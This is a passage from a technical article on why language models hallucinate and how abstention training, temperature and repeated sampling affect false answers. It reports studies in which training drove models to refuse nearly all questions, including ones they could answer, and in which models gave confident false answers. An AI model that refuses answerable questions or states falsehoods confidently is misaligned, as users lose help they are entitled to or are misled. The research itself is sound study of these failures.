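5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as training data.

The last step can miss questions that the model sometimes gets right. Meta does not specify the number of samples or what counts as "consistently". Suppose it drew ten samples and required all of them to be wrong. A question that Llama 3 answers correctly one time in five would then get a refusal only 11% of the time, even though 80% of its answers at temperature 1 are false.

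More samples widen this gap. For a similar method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues drew 256 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.6, and changed the training response to "I don't know" only if none was correct. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly in each sample, the question counts as known 92% of the time. Such a rule protects correct answers because it doesn't train the model to refuse half-known questions, but the model also keeps its false answers to those questions.

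The choice of questions leaves other gaps. Every question in Meta's procedure concerns something in the pretraining text, so the procedure produces no refusals for facts the text never mentions, and the model has to generalize to them. It also produces no refusal for a question that first draws vague answers, even if another wording would have drawn a specific false claim. The passage may also be wrong. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data is not always factually consistent or correct, and it collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

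Wei and colleagues' measurements suggest that these gaps matter a lot. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through Meta's post-training, yet even with greedy decoding it gave false answers far more often than it abstained.

R-Tuning helped less than one might expect:

| Model and training, CRAG from memory | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
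| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% |

For Llama, the extra abstentions replaced more correct answers than false ones. R-Tuning also made the model abstain needlessly on other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems outside the training data, the share of correct answers fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4% after R-Tuning, because the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems. So a supervised model can abstain too little on the questions the labels were meant to cover and far too much on others.

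The labels can also go out of date, because a developer probes the model once, before training, and training then changes what the model can answer. Wei and colleagues say this is probably why labels from the same kind of probe did not improve their three-way reward.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, make the decision token by token instead. When a demonstration contains a fact the model doesn't know, their training lets the model put probability on a special rejection token, so it doesn't have to learn to state that fact confidently. This reduced hallucination in three models on six question-answering datasets.

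Supervised training thus leaves two kinds of error. If 5% of the demonstrations for a recognizable type of question give an answer instead of abstaining, false answers appear in a few samples, and greedy decoding removes them. The other kind occurs when the labels miss a question and the model answers it falsely most of the time. This error is rigid, meaning greedy decoding doesn't remove it.

### Where the KL penalty stops the gate

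Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize average reward rather than to match a mixture of answers. If abstaining earns more on average than guessing, the model does best to abstain every time it cannot answer a question. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 2 moved in this direction when it earned +2 for a correct answer, −3 for an error and 0 for abstaining. It abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining also earned −3, it guessed at random instead.

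This argument and the rest of the analysis assume that the grader recognizes errors. Many developers use a reward model as the grader, which is a second network that predicts how good a response is. Kang and colleagues showed that reward models also tend to rate unfamiliar responses like the unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those examples were all correct, the reward model tends to rate unfamiliar false claims as correct.

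Even with a perfect grader, a KL penalty stops the model from reaching complete abstention. Che and colleagues work out where it stops in the simplest case, in which each question has its own gate. From here on, v is the logit of answering, so its sign is reversed from earlier sections, and the model answers with probability p = σ(v). If an error loses λ points, as before, and the model's answer has a chance q of being right, the expected score of answering is

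m = q − λ(1 − q)

Training tries to increase the average score, pm, minus β times the KL divergence between the current gate and the original one. The divergence is

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

where p₀ = σ(v₀) is the original probability of answering. Differentiating with respect to v gives the force on the gate:

p(1 − p) [m − β(v − v₀)]

The force is zero when the bracket is zero, so the gate comes to rest at

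v = v₀ + m/β

Suppose a model starts at v₀ = 2, so it answers in 88% of samples, and its answer has a 30% chance of being right. With λ = 1, m is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If β is 0.1, the gate settles at 2 − 4 = −2, and the model still answers in 12% of samples. Since 70% of those answers are false, about 8% of its responses are hallucinations. If β is 0.01, the gate settles at −38, and the model practically never answers.

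The table adds a question on which guessing is nearly worthwhile, with a 45% chance of being right and therefore m = −0.1.

| β | Still answers, if 30% likely to be right | Still answers, if 45% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.01 | practically 0% | 0.03% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. At the top of this range, the KL penalty can preserve many answers to questions close to the threshold, but it cannot explain false answers to questions the model has little chance of getting right. Wei and colleagues used a β of 0.001. With that value and the starting point above, the model would still answer in more than 1% of samples only if its chance of being right was between about 49.7% and 50%. If this description of the gate is roughly accurate, the KL penalty caused very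 few of the errors that remained after their training.

### The last few per cent take the longest

A resting point matters only if training gets there. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gate moves at a speed of

dv/dt = m p(1 − p)

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. A change in v changes the probability by a further factor of p(1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = m p²(1 − p)²

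When p is small and m is negative, this is close to −|m|p². The solution is

1/p ≈ 1/p₀ + |m|t

so after long training p is roughly 1/(|m|t), whatever its starting value.

The equation contains a square because two effects multiply. A model that answers in 1% of samples incurs the penalty for a false answer in at most 1% of them, so training rarely adjusts the gate. Each adjustment also changes the probability of answering very little, because the logistic curve is nearly flat that far from its centre.

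For the question with m = −0.4, starting from 88%, the full equation gives these times:

| Probability of answering | Training time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,560 |
| 0.01% | 25,100 |

Training cuts the probability of a false answer from 88% to 10% in 61 units of time. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes more than 2,200 units, and each further tenfold cut takes about ten times as long as the one before. At β = 0.01 the probability would eventually settle at about 3 in 10¹⁷, but no training run would last long enough to get there.

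This strongly supports the second premise of the sampling argument, because the model still sometimes answers even though the reward is right and the grader is perfect. If training stops when the probability of answering is 1%, greedy decoding will always abstain on this question, while sampling at T = 1 will produce an answer in one response out of 100, and that answer has a 70% chance of being false.

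The exact exponent may not hold for real models, however. Che and colleagues point out that it depends on how the network's parameters control the gate. Many training programs also use optimizers that enlarge small gradients, which can speed up the end of the process. A real model does not have a separate gate for each question, so what it learns from one obscure question can make it abstain on others.

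### Errors too rare to sample

In practice the model learns from a limited number of samples rather than exact averages, and once errors are rare, most samples contain none. GRPO uses only the reward differences within a group of responses, so a group with identical rewards gives no gradient from the reward, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves.

Suppose the model gives a false answer with probability p and otherwise abstains. A group of 16 samples then contains no false answer with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. For p = 1% this is 85%, so 85% of the groups for this question give no gradient from the reward. The share depends on the size of the group:

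| Probability of a false answer | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula for a reward with two values, p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the group size. The first term, for groups in which every response is of the rare kind, is negligible here.

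This is the same slowdown as in the equation for dp/dt. The equation gives the average push, and the table shows that this average comes from a few groups with a push and many with none. This unevenness matters in a short training run. Wei and colleagues tried between one and three passes through their training questions. With three passes and groups of 16, the model would sample each question 48 times. At p = 1%, there is a 62% chance that none of these samples contains a false answer, in which case the reward never acts directly on false answers to that question. The model can then learn to abstain more reliably on it only by generalizing from other questions.

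A group with a single error also gives a weaker signal than an evenly divided one. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible gradient from the reward grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With one false answer and 15 abstentions, that standard deviation is about half what it would be with eight of each.

Groups with identical rewards still have some effect through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL term dominated the updates in training on 190 math problems that a small Qwen model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. If a model has learned to abstain, this term pulls it back towards answering as it did before. The pull is small on average. At β = 0.01, the pull on a gate that has moved from 2 to −4.6 is 0.07, compared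 with a push of 0.4 from the reward in our example.

Developers can discard the groups with identical rewards and keep sampling until they have enough useful ones, as the DAPO method does. Each update then moves the gate further, but at p = 1% it takes about seven groups of 16 to find one that contains a false answer. Che and colleagues prove that the expected effect of the reward per sample stays exactly the same, so discarding groups doesn't reduce the total number of samples needed.

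### How normalization changes the penalty

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how fast p falls. While p is well above 1/G, the gate is proportional to the square root of p rather than to p itself. The probability then falls roughly as 1/t², so a tenfold reduction takes only about three times the training. Once p is below about 1/G, or 6% for groups of 16, it falls more slowly, as 1/t again.

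To test these predictions, Che and colleagues trained a four-parameter gate on a fixed signal from a language model. The gate's speed varied as p to the power 0.507 with normalization, close to the predicted 0.5, and as p to the power 0.951 without it, where the theory predicts 1. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 moved the point at which the law changes by a factor of 3.79, close to the expected 4.

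A less obvious effect of normalization is that it can cancel the penalty the developer chose. Take a group with one false answer and 15 abstentions. The average reward is −λ/16 and the standard deviation is λ√15/16, so the advantage of the false answer is

(−λ + λ/16) / (λ√15/16) = −√15

or about −3.9. The penalty λ has dropped out. A correct answer alone among 15 abstentions gets +3.9 by the same calculation. When answers are rare, the model therefore learns as if λ were 1, and it becomes more likely to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

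Suppose the developer sets λ = 4.5, so that the model should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right. On a question the model has a 70% chance of getting right, training lowers the probability of answering when answers are common and raises it when they are rare. These effects balance at a probability on the order of 1/G, so larger groups would lower it. If the model settled at answering 6% of the time, it would give a false answer in about 2% of samples, and longer training would not change that. With λ = 1 the problem does not arise, because normalization imposes the penalty the developer wanted.

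### When the model stops answering

If slow training leaves false answers, a harsher penalty or a longer run might seem to be the remedy. Che and colleagues prove that this can instead produce a model that refuses nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Their proof needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share the part of the network that controls the gate, and the signal it uses has a limited range.
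- Abstaining is one of the actions that the model samples and gets rewards for during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, if each question had its own gate, the model would end up answering the easy questions and abstaining on the hard ones.

With a shared gate, training on hard questions lowers the probability of answering every question. If there are many hard questions and the penalty for a false answer is high, their effect at first outweighs that of the easy ones. The model then almost never samples an answer to an easy question, so it almost never receives the reward that would make it more likely to answer again. The KL penalty does not correct this, because its gradient contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the reward gradient, and both shrink together.

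The KL penalty for complete abstention is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, abstaining on everything has a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question. If answers score −0.4 on average, the original model loses 0.35 points per question, so abstaining on everything is a large improvement. The developer would not see the problem in the training curve either, because the average reward rises towards zero, roughly as −1/t, as the model stops answering, which looks like steady progress.

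Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using trivia questions and a penalty that puts the threshold at 82%. Of the training questions, 80% were hard (the model was right 15% to 35% of the time) and 20% were easy (it was right at least 90% of the time). Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering.

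The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten updates. After 8,000 updates it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run supports their explanation. It used the same questions and KL penalty but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median on the easy questions stayed at 100%. By the end of the main runs, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, the gradient from the reward was still 108.

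A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B ended differently. This model was more cautious from the start and answered only about half of the easy questions when allowed to abstain. Its probability of answering them also collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 updates. It recovered somewhere between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 100%, but the average was only 65%, so the model still refused a sizeable minority of the easy questions. The theory predicts such a recovery, but not at a time a developer could count on.

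These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but the researchers built the training mixture to trigger it. They tested one family of models on short questions and have not tested refusals in free text, where no single token decides whether the model refuses. They also cite AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard that deducts a point for each error. At its launch, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero, and they argue that training with the same rule would at first push such models towards refusing. Their argument depends on a model abstaining whenever its confidence is below a sharp threshold, which the leaderboard does not test.

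Wei and colleagues' three-way reward did not cause a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that, because the questions or web pages were curated, answering gained points on average. That explanation fits the tests with web pages better than the tests from memory. From memory, the model trained with the binary reward answered every CRAG question and got only 42.8% right, so it would have lost points at λ = 1. If the training questions were about as hard, answering lost points on average in training too, which is the first condition for collapse. Yet the model trained with the three-way reward still answered 55% of the test questions. A large network may well separate easy questions from hard ones better than the theory's gate, which has only a limited signal.

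A faulty grader can bring the collapse back. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96% of the questions, answered 3.6% falsely, and answered almost none correctly. A rule-based check tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected wording, so answering may have earned less reward than abstaining on almost every question. To avoid this, Che and colleagues propose training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only afterwards. Developers who still reward abstention have to limit the pressure towards it with a milder penalty or a shorter training run, both of which leave more probability on false answers.

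## What lower temperature and repeated sampling fix

Training leaves some false answers, so developers and users also try to prevent or catch them when the model responds, by lowering the temperature or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Both methods also test whether random draws cause most hallucinations. If they do, a lower temperature should remove many hallucinations, and repeated samples should often disagree.

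### Near-certain errors under greedy decoding

Random draws cannot explain a false answer that a model gives under greedy decoding with a probability close to 1. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted such answers in the base and post-trained versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and the table gives the number of answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

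| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Increase | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14-fold | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35-fold | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16-fold | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10-fold | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20-fold | 4% → 23% |

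The base models were wrong on 3 or 4% of their near-certain answers, about the rate expected of a calibrated model. After post-training, they were wrong on between 10 and 25%. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false statements, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

Near-certain errors increased at each stage of training in Tülu 3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, with a version published after each one. They rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on demonstrations, 621 after training on preferences and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This fits the earlier finding that post-training can act like a lower temperature built into the weights.

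Judging by Huang and colleagues' counts, the chat format seems to matter at least as much as the changed weights in the increase in near-certain errors, although they attribute most of the increase to the weights. The base version of Llama 3 8B made 18 such errors. The post-trained version made 637 in its usual chat format and 108 with a bare question-and-answer prompt, so the weights alone account for only about 15% of the increase. The weights account for about a third of it for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. The counts also vary between experiments. Qwen3-8B's near-certain errors increased 35-fold in the main comparison but only tenfold in the comparison of prompts. Post-training clearly made near-certain errors more common, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

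### Drawing the same answers again

Huang and colleagues then took 1,000 near-certain errors from the post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. The table shows how often the same false answer recurred and how often the correct one appeared.

| Temperature | Mistral: same error | Mistral: correct | Qwen: same error | Qwen: correct |
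|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At T = 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral's errors were rigid, and adding a top-p of 0.9 changed this by less than a percentage point. At T = 1, fewer than half persisted, but most of the new answers were also wrong. For these questions, lowering the temperature only makes the model give the false answer more often.

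Raising the temperature rarely produces the correct answer because its first token often ranks far below the model's top choice. In near-certain errors on PopQA, that token had a median rank of 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen. On TriviaQA, whose subjects are better known, the median ranks were 6 and 5. Mistral's logit for the false token exceeded the correct one's by 9.8 on average. That gap makes the false token about 18,000 times as likely at T = 1. At T = 2 the ratio is still about 130, and thousands of irrelevant tokens also become more likely. The correct answers that did appear at T = 1 must have come mainly from questions with a much smaller gap.

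Huang and colleagues describe the persistence figures in some places as a share of errors and in others as a share of samples. A four-token answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 95% has a total probability of about 81%, so it should appear in at least 81% of samples at T = 1. Mistral's 44.1% is well below this. Either the figure counts only errors that recurred in nearly every sample, or many of the answers were much longer than four tokens. The downward trend is therefore more informative than any single value.

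These results also give little evidence about the share of all hallucinations that are rigid. Near-certain errors made up only 5 to 16% of the post-trained models' wrong answers, and the less confident ones would presumably vary more. Starting from greedy errors also leaves out every question on which greedy decoding gives a good response but sampling at T = 1 sometimes gives a false one, which is the kind of error the sampling argument predicts.

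The researchers did not train any of the models specifically to abstain, although Meta's standard post-training for Llama includes some refusals. They also prompted the models for "only the entity name", which discourages answers such as "I don't know". A model with thorough abstention training could have far fewer rigid errors, or different ones.

### Drawing abstentions again

Abstentions can be tested the same way. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems in which the given facts settled whether a conclusion was true or false, and added "Unknown" as a third option. Three commercial models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of these problems. They chose it on 85.1% of other problems, which the facts did not settle.

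Temperature made little difference to the abstention rate, which rose by at most 7.4 percentage points on the answerable problems between T = 0 and T = 2. Adding the third option had a much larger effect, even when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean". One model's response described picking "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The temperature sweep covers only Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, because only their endpoints applied the temperature setting. The other commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, gave the same distribution of answers at T = 0 and T = 2. Without this check, an ignored setting would have looked like a model whose answers don't change with temperature. Olmo needed a top-k of 20 because it never reached a final answer at T = 2 without one. The researchers warn that the commercial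 models, which ran on a partner company's servers, performed very differently from the public versions.

A flat average can hide gains and losses on individual questions, so repeated draws are more informative. Ling and colleagues took the answerable problems on which a model had abstained and asked each one three more times. The model abstained all three times in 66.1% of cases, compared with the 8.2% expected if every draw had the model's average abstention rate. They conclude that the abstentions are not random noise.

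That comparison rules out a model that often answers these problems instead of abstaining, but not one that occasionally does. If the model had an 87% chance of abstaining on each problem, it would also abstain three times in a row on 66% of them, and about one draw in eight would produce an answer. The result fits equally well with a model that always abstains on most of the problems and only sometimes on the rest. The redraws also used "the default temperature". If that was 0, as in most of the experiments, repeated abstention is unsurprising.

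These problems test deduction from stated facts. A model's answers may vary more or less across samples when it can't recall someone's birthday than when it fails to follow a proof, so the sweep is only indirect evidence about missing knowledge.

### Asking twice and comparing

Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech turned disagreement between samples into a reason to abstain. They tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using default settings:

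1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

The researchers scored each model with and without this check, using two versions of the prompt. One contained only the question, and the other also gave the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Each cell shows the average score for a single answer, followed by the score with the check.

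| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, errors lose 1 point | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, errors lose 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

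When the scoring rule was unstated and errors carried no penalty, the score was just accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model. When each error lost a point, the check raised every score. It also helped when the rule was stated, including at penalties of 3 and 9 points. The small gains in the column with a stated rule and no penalty come from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

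Stating the penalty gave some of the same improvement without a second sample. It raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check alone did. The check helped GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did, and every model scored best with both. The check is expensive because each response requires two answers and a judgement. The full experiment cost $2,779.

Subtracting the score with a 1-point penalty from the score without one gives the share of false answers. With the rule unstated, the results are:

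| Model | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

About 32% of the false answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok survived the check, compared with about 67% of Claude's. If the model judges consistency correctly, these percentages are the chance that a second sample agrees with a false first one, so most false answers from the first three models depended on the random draw of the sample.

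A lower temperature would not necessarily have made these models abstain. For GPT-5, the check removed false answers to 30% of the questions. The other sample was correct in at most 7 of those 30 percentage points, because the check removed correct answers to only 7% of the questions. It was an abstention in at most another 7 points, because GPT-5 abstained in only 7% of its responses. So GPT-5 gave two different false answers on at least 16% of the questions. Greedy decoding would usually replace each pair with a single, fixed false answer.

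The abstention rates also limit how many false answers can come from questions on which the model usually abstains. If a model abstains on a question more than half the time, it must answer falsely less often than it abstains. Across all such questions, its rate of false answers therefore cannot exceed its total abstention rate. These questions can account for at most about 7 of GPT-5's 44 percentage points of false answers, 4 of Grok's 47 and 1 of Gemini's 28, give or take a point or two for rounding.

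This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the sampling argument, at least for these three models on difficult questions with an ordinary prompt. These models seldom abstained, whereas Claude abstained on a third of the questions, so the same limit would allow many of its errors to be stray draws. But two thirds of Claude's errors recurred in a second sample, perhaps because it had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. If so, better abstention training would leave fewer errors, but a larger share of them would recur across samples, though one model is too few to establish this.

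### Measuring disagreement in meaning

A comparison of two answers gives a yes or a no. With more samples, one can measure how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They sample ten answers to a question and put two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is

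−Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability of group c. In the simplest version, that is just the share of samples in the group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.3.

When the researchers asked a Llama 2 chat model about the function of a protein called STARD10, its answers ranged from cell movement to cell division to fat metabolism, so the entropy was high. The model always answered Portugal when asked which country has fado as its national music. Grouping answers by meaning can also mislead. The model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method treated this difference in detail as uncertainty.

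Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, scored 0.69.

For longer texts, the method breaks the text into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers. Regenerating each sentence would not work, because one sample of a biography might cover the person's family at that point and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4. It detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

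The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If nine of ten samples give the same false answer and one differs, the entropy is 0.33, the same as for nine correct answers and one wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors that change with the random draw, and they exclude consistent errors such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

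Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy scored 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, almost chance, after post-training. This near-chance result does not hold for post-trained models in general, because Farquhar and colleagues obtained 0.78 to 0.81 with chat and instruction-tuned models, including a version of Mistral 7B. The choice of answers is a more likely explanation, because selecting answers with a probability near 1 removes most of the variation that such methods measure. In a related test on only near-certain answers, agreement among ten samples scored 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen.

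Lowering the temperature also removes the variation between answers. Under greedy decoding all ten answers are the same, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. In the sweep on Mistral, the score for agreement as a sign of correctness rose from 0.50 at T = 0 to 0.55 at T = 1. A developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore sample at a fairly high temperature, even if the user sees only a greedy answer.

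### Reporting confidence and setting the threshold later

A model can still rate a rigid error as doubtful. A developer can use that by training the model to answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be right. Ordinary software then replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the reported probability is too low. Che and colleagues propose this to avoid the collapse into constant refusal, since every sample contains an answer that the grader can score.

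The reward has to make honest reports pay. Suppose the model reports a confidence c, and y is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward is

y − (c − y)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports confidence c, the expected penalty from the squared term is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest at c = p. For an answer with a 30% chance, the expected penalty is 0.21 points if the model reports 30% and 0.57 if it reports 90%. When the model reports honestly, its total expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

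The developer can then choose the threshold after training. If errors carry a penalty of λ, as on a test, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). A quiz app might use 50% and a medical service 90%, using the same model.

When the model reports its confidence and software withholds any answer below a threshold, a fixed rule makes the final decision to abstain, not sampling. With a threshold of 75%, the software always withholds an answer reported at 20%, whereas a model that decides for itself and abstains in 95% of samples gives a false answer in one sample in 20. But the model also samples the confidence report. If it reports 20% in 19 samples and 80% in the twentieth, the software still lets one false answer in 20 through. Averaging several reports, or computing the average directly from the probabilities of the possible numbers, would largely prevent this.

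The harder problem is whether a model's confidence helps distinguish correct answers from errors. Huang and colleagues withheld the least confident fifth of all near-certain answers, as measured by token probabilities. This raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. These results are for models that had not been trained to report confidence, and there is some room for improvement. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity distinguished near-certain correct answers from near-certain errors with a score of about 0.8, although it may partly have detected how obscure the subject was.

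Instructions can change how confident a model must be before it answers. Huang and colleagues told models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Qwen3-8B then withheld 74.8% of its near-certain errors, along with 34.8% of its near-certain correct answers. Requiring 60% agreement among five samples removed only 1.5% of the same errors. Many of the errors that hardly changed under resampling were therefore guesses that Qwen could withhold. The instruction had much less effect on Mistral-7B, which withheld 7.8% of its errors and 2.8% of its correct answers.

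The OpenAI and Georgia Tech researchers observed the opposite shift in GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, it normally abstained on 63.2% of the questions and answered 20.8% incorrectly. When told that only correct answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess, it abstained on 1.5% and answered 76.7% incorrectly. Correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, and most of the original abstentions had prevented an error.

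### Sampling-dependent and rigid errors

Errors that depend on sampling take two forms, and temperature affects them differently. In one, the model usually abstains but occasionally gives a false answer. In the other, the model nearly always answers but gives a different false answer each time. The table compares both with a rigid error. It shows the share of responses that are hallucinations for three invented questions that the model cannot answer correctly.

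| Method | Abstains 95%, one false answer 5% | Abstains 10%, thirty false answers 3% each | Abstains 10%, one false answer 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at T = 1 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| One sample at T = 0.5 | 0.3% | 73% or 99% | 99% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% or 100% | 100% |
| Two samples at T = 1 must agree | 0.25% | 2.7% | 81% |
| Three samples at T = 1 must agree | 0.01% | 0.1% | 73% |

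In the middle column, the lower value applies if each false answer begins with a different token, and the higher value applies if they all begin with the same words, as in the birthday example.

Lowering the temperature works well only in the left-hand column, where abstention is already the most likely response. Requiring repeated samples to agree also works when the false answers vary, which was the more common case for GPT-5 on SimpleQA. Neither method reduces the rigid error much, and a low temperature makes it slightly more frequent. Requiring more samples to agree reduces it only slowly, and rejects some correct answers on questions the model usually gets right.

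A confidence threshold can remove an error even if the model repeats it in every sample, as long as the model reports low confidence in it. It misses errors that the model rates as highly as real memories, and false associations are often errors of this kind. Removing those requires information from outside the model, such as a search result that contradicts the answer, or further training on the fact.

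## Measuring hallucination when answers vary between runs

A test that asks each question once can give the same score to a model that repeats the same errors on every run and a model that errs only when sampling happens to pick a false answer, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions, and neither can answer any of them. One always gives false answers to the same 100 questions and abstains on the rest. The other has a 10% chance of giving a false answer on each question, and otherwise gives the same one-token abstention.

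| Measurement | Always wrong on a tenth of the questions | Wrong a tenth of the time on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are hallucinations, one run | 10% | 10% |
| Questions with a hallucination in both of two runs | 10% | 1% |
| Questions with at least one hallucination in ten runs | 10% | 65% |
| Responses that are hallucinations, greedy decoding | 10% | 0% |

More questions would make the 10% in the first row more precise, but both models would still get the same score. Running the same questions a second time would distinguish them. If p_i is the chance of a hallucination on question i, the share of questions with a hallucination in both runs is the average of p_i². This average equals the square of the overall rate plus the variance of p_i across questions. For the second model the variance is zero, so the share is 0.1² = 1%.

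Real models presumably fall in between. If a model hallucinates on 10% of questions in each of two runs, and on 4% of questions in both, it has a 40% chance of hallucinating again in the second run on a question where it hallucinated in the first.

The grader also has to record what each false answer was, because a model can be wrong in every run without repeating itself.

### Repeated runs and zero counts

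With Q questions, the expected hallucination rate per response is the mean of the per-question rates:

H = (1/Q) Σ p_i

To estimate p_i, one divides the number of hallucinations on question i by the number of runs. The chance of seeing at least one hallucination in n independent samples of a question is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model answers a question falsely in 1% of samples, the chance of at least one false answer is about 10% after ten samples and 63% after 100. A single tester would probably miss the false answer, but it is likely to reach someone if 100 people ask the same question.

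For a set of questions, one has to apply the formula to each question and average the results. Putting the overall rate of 10% into the formula instead gives 65% for ten runs, which is right for the second model above but far too high for the first. The result also grows with the number of runs, so a share of questions with "at least one error" means little unless that number is known.

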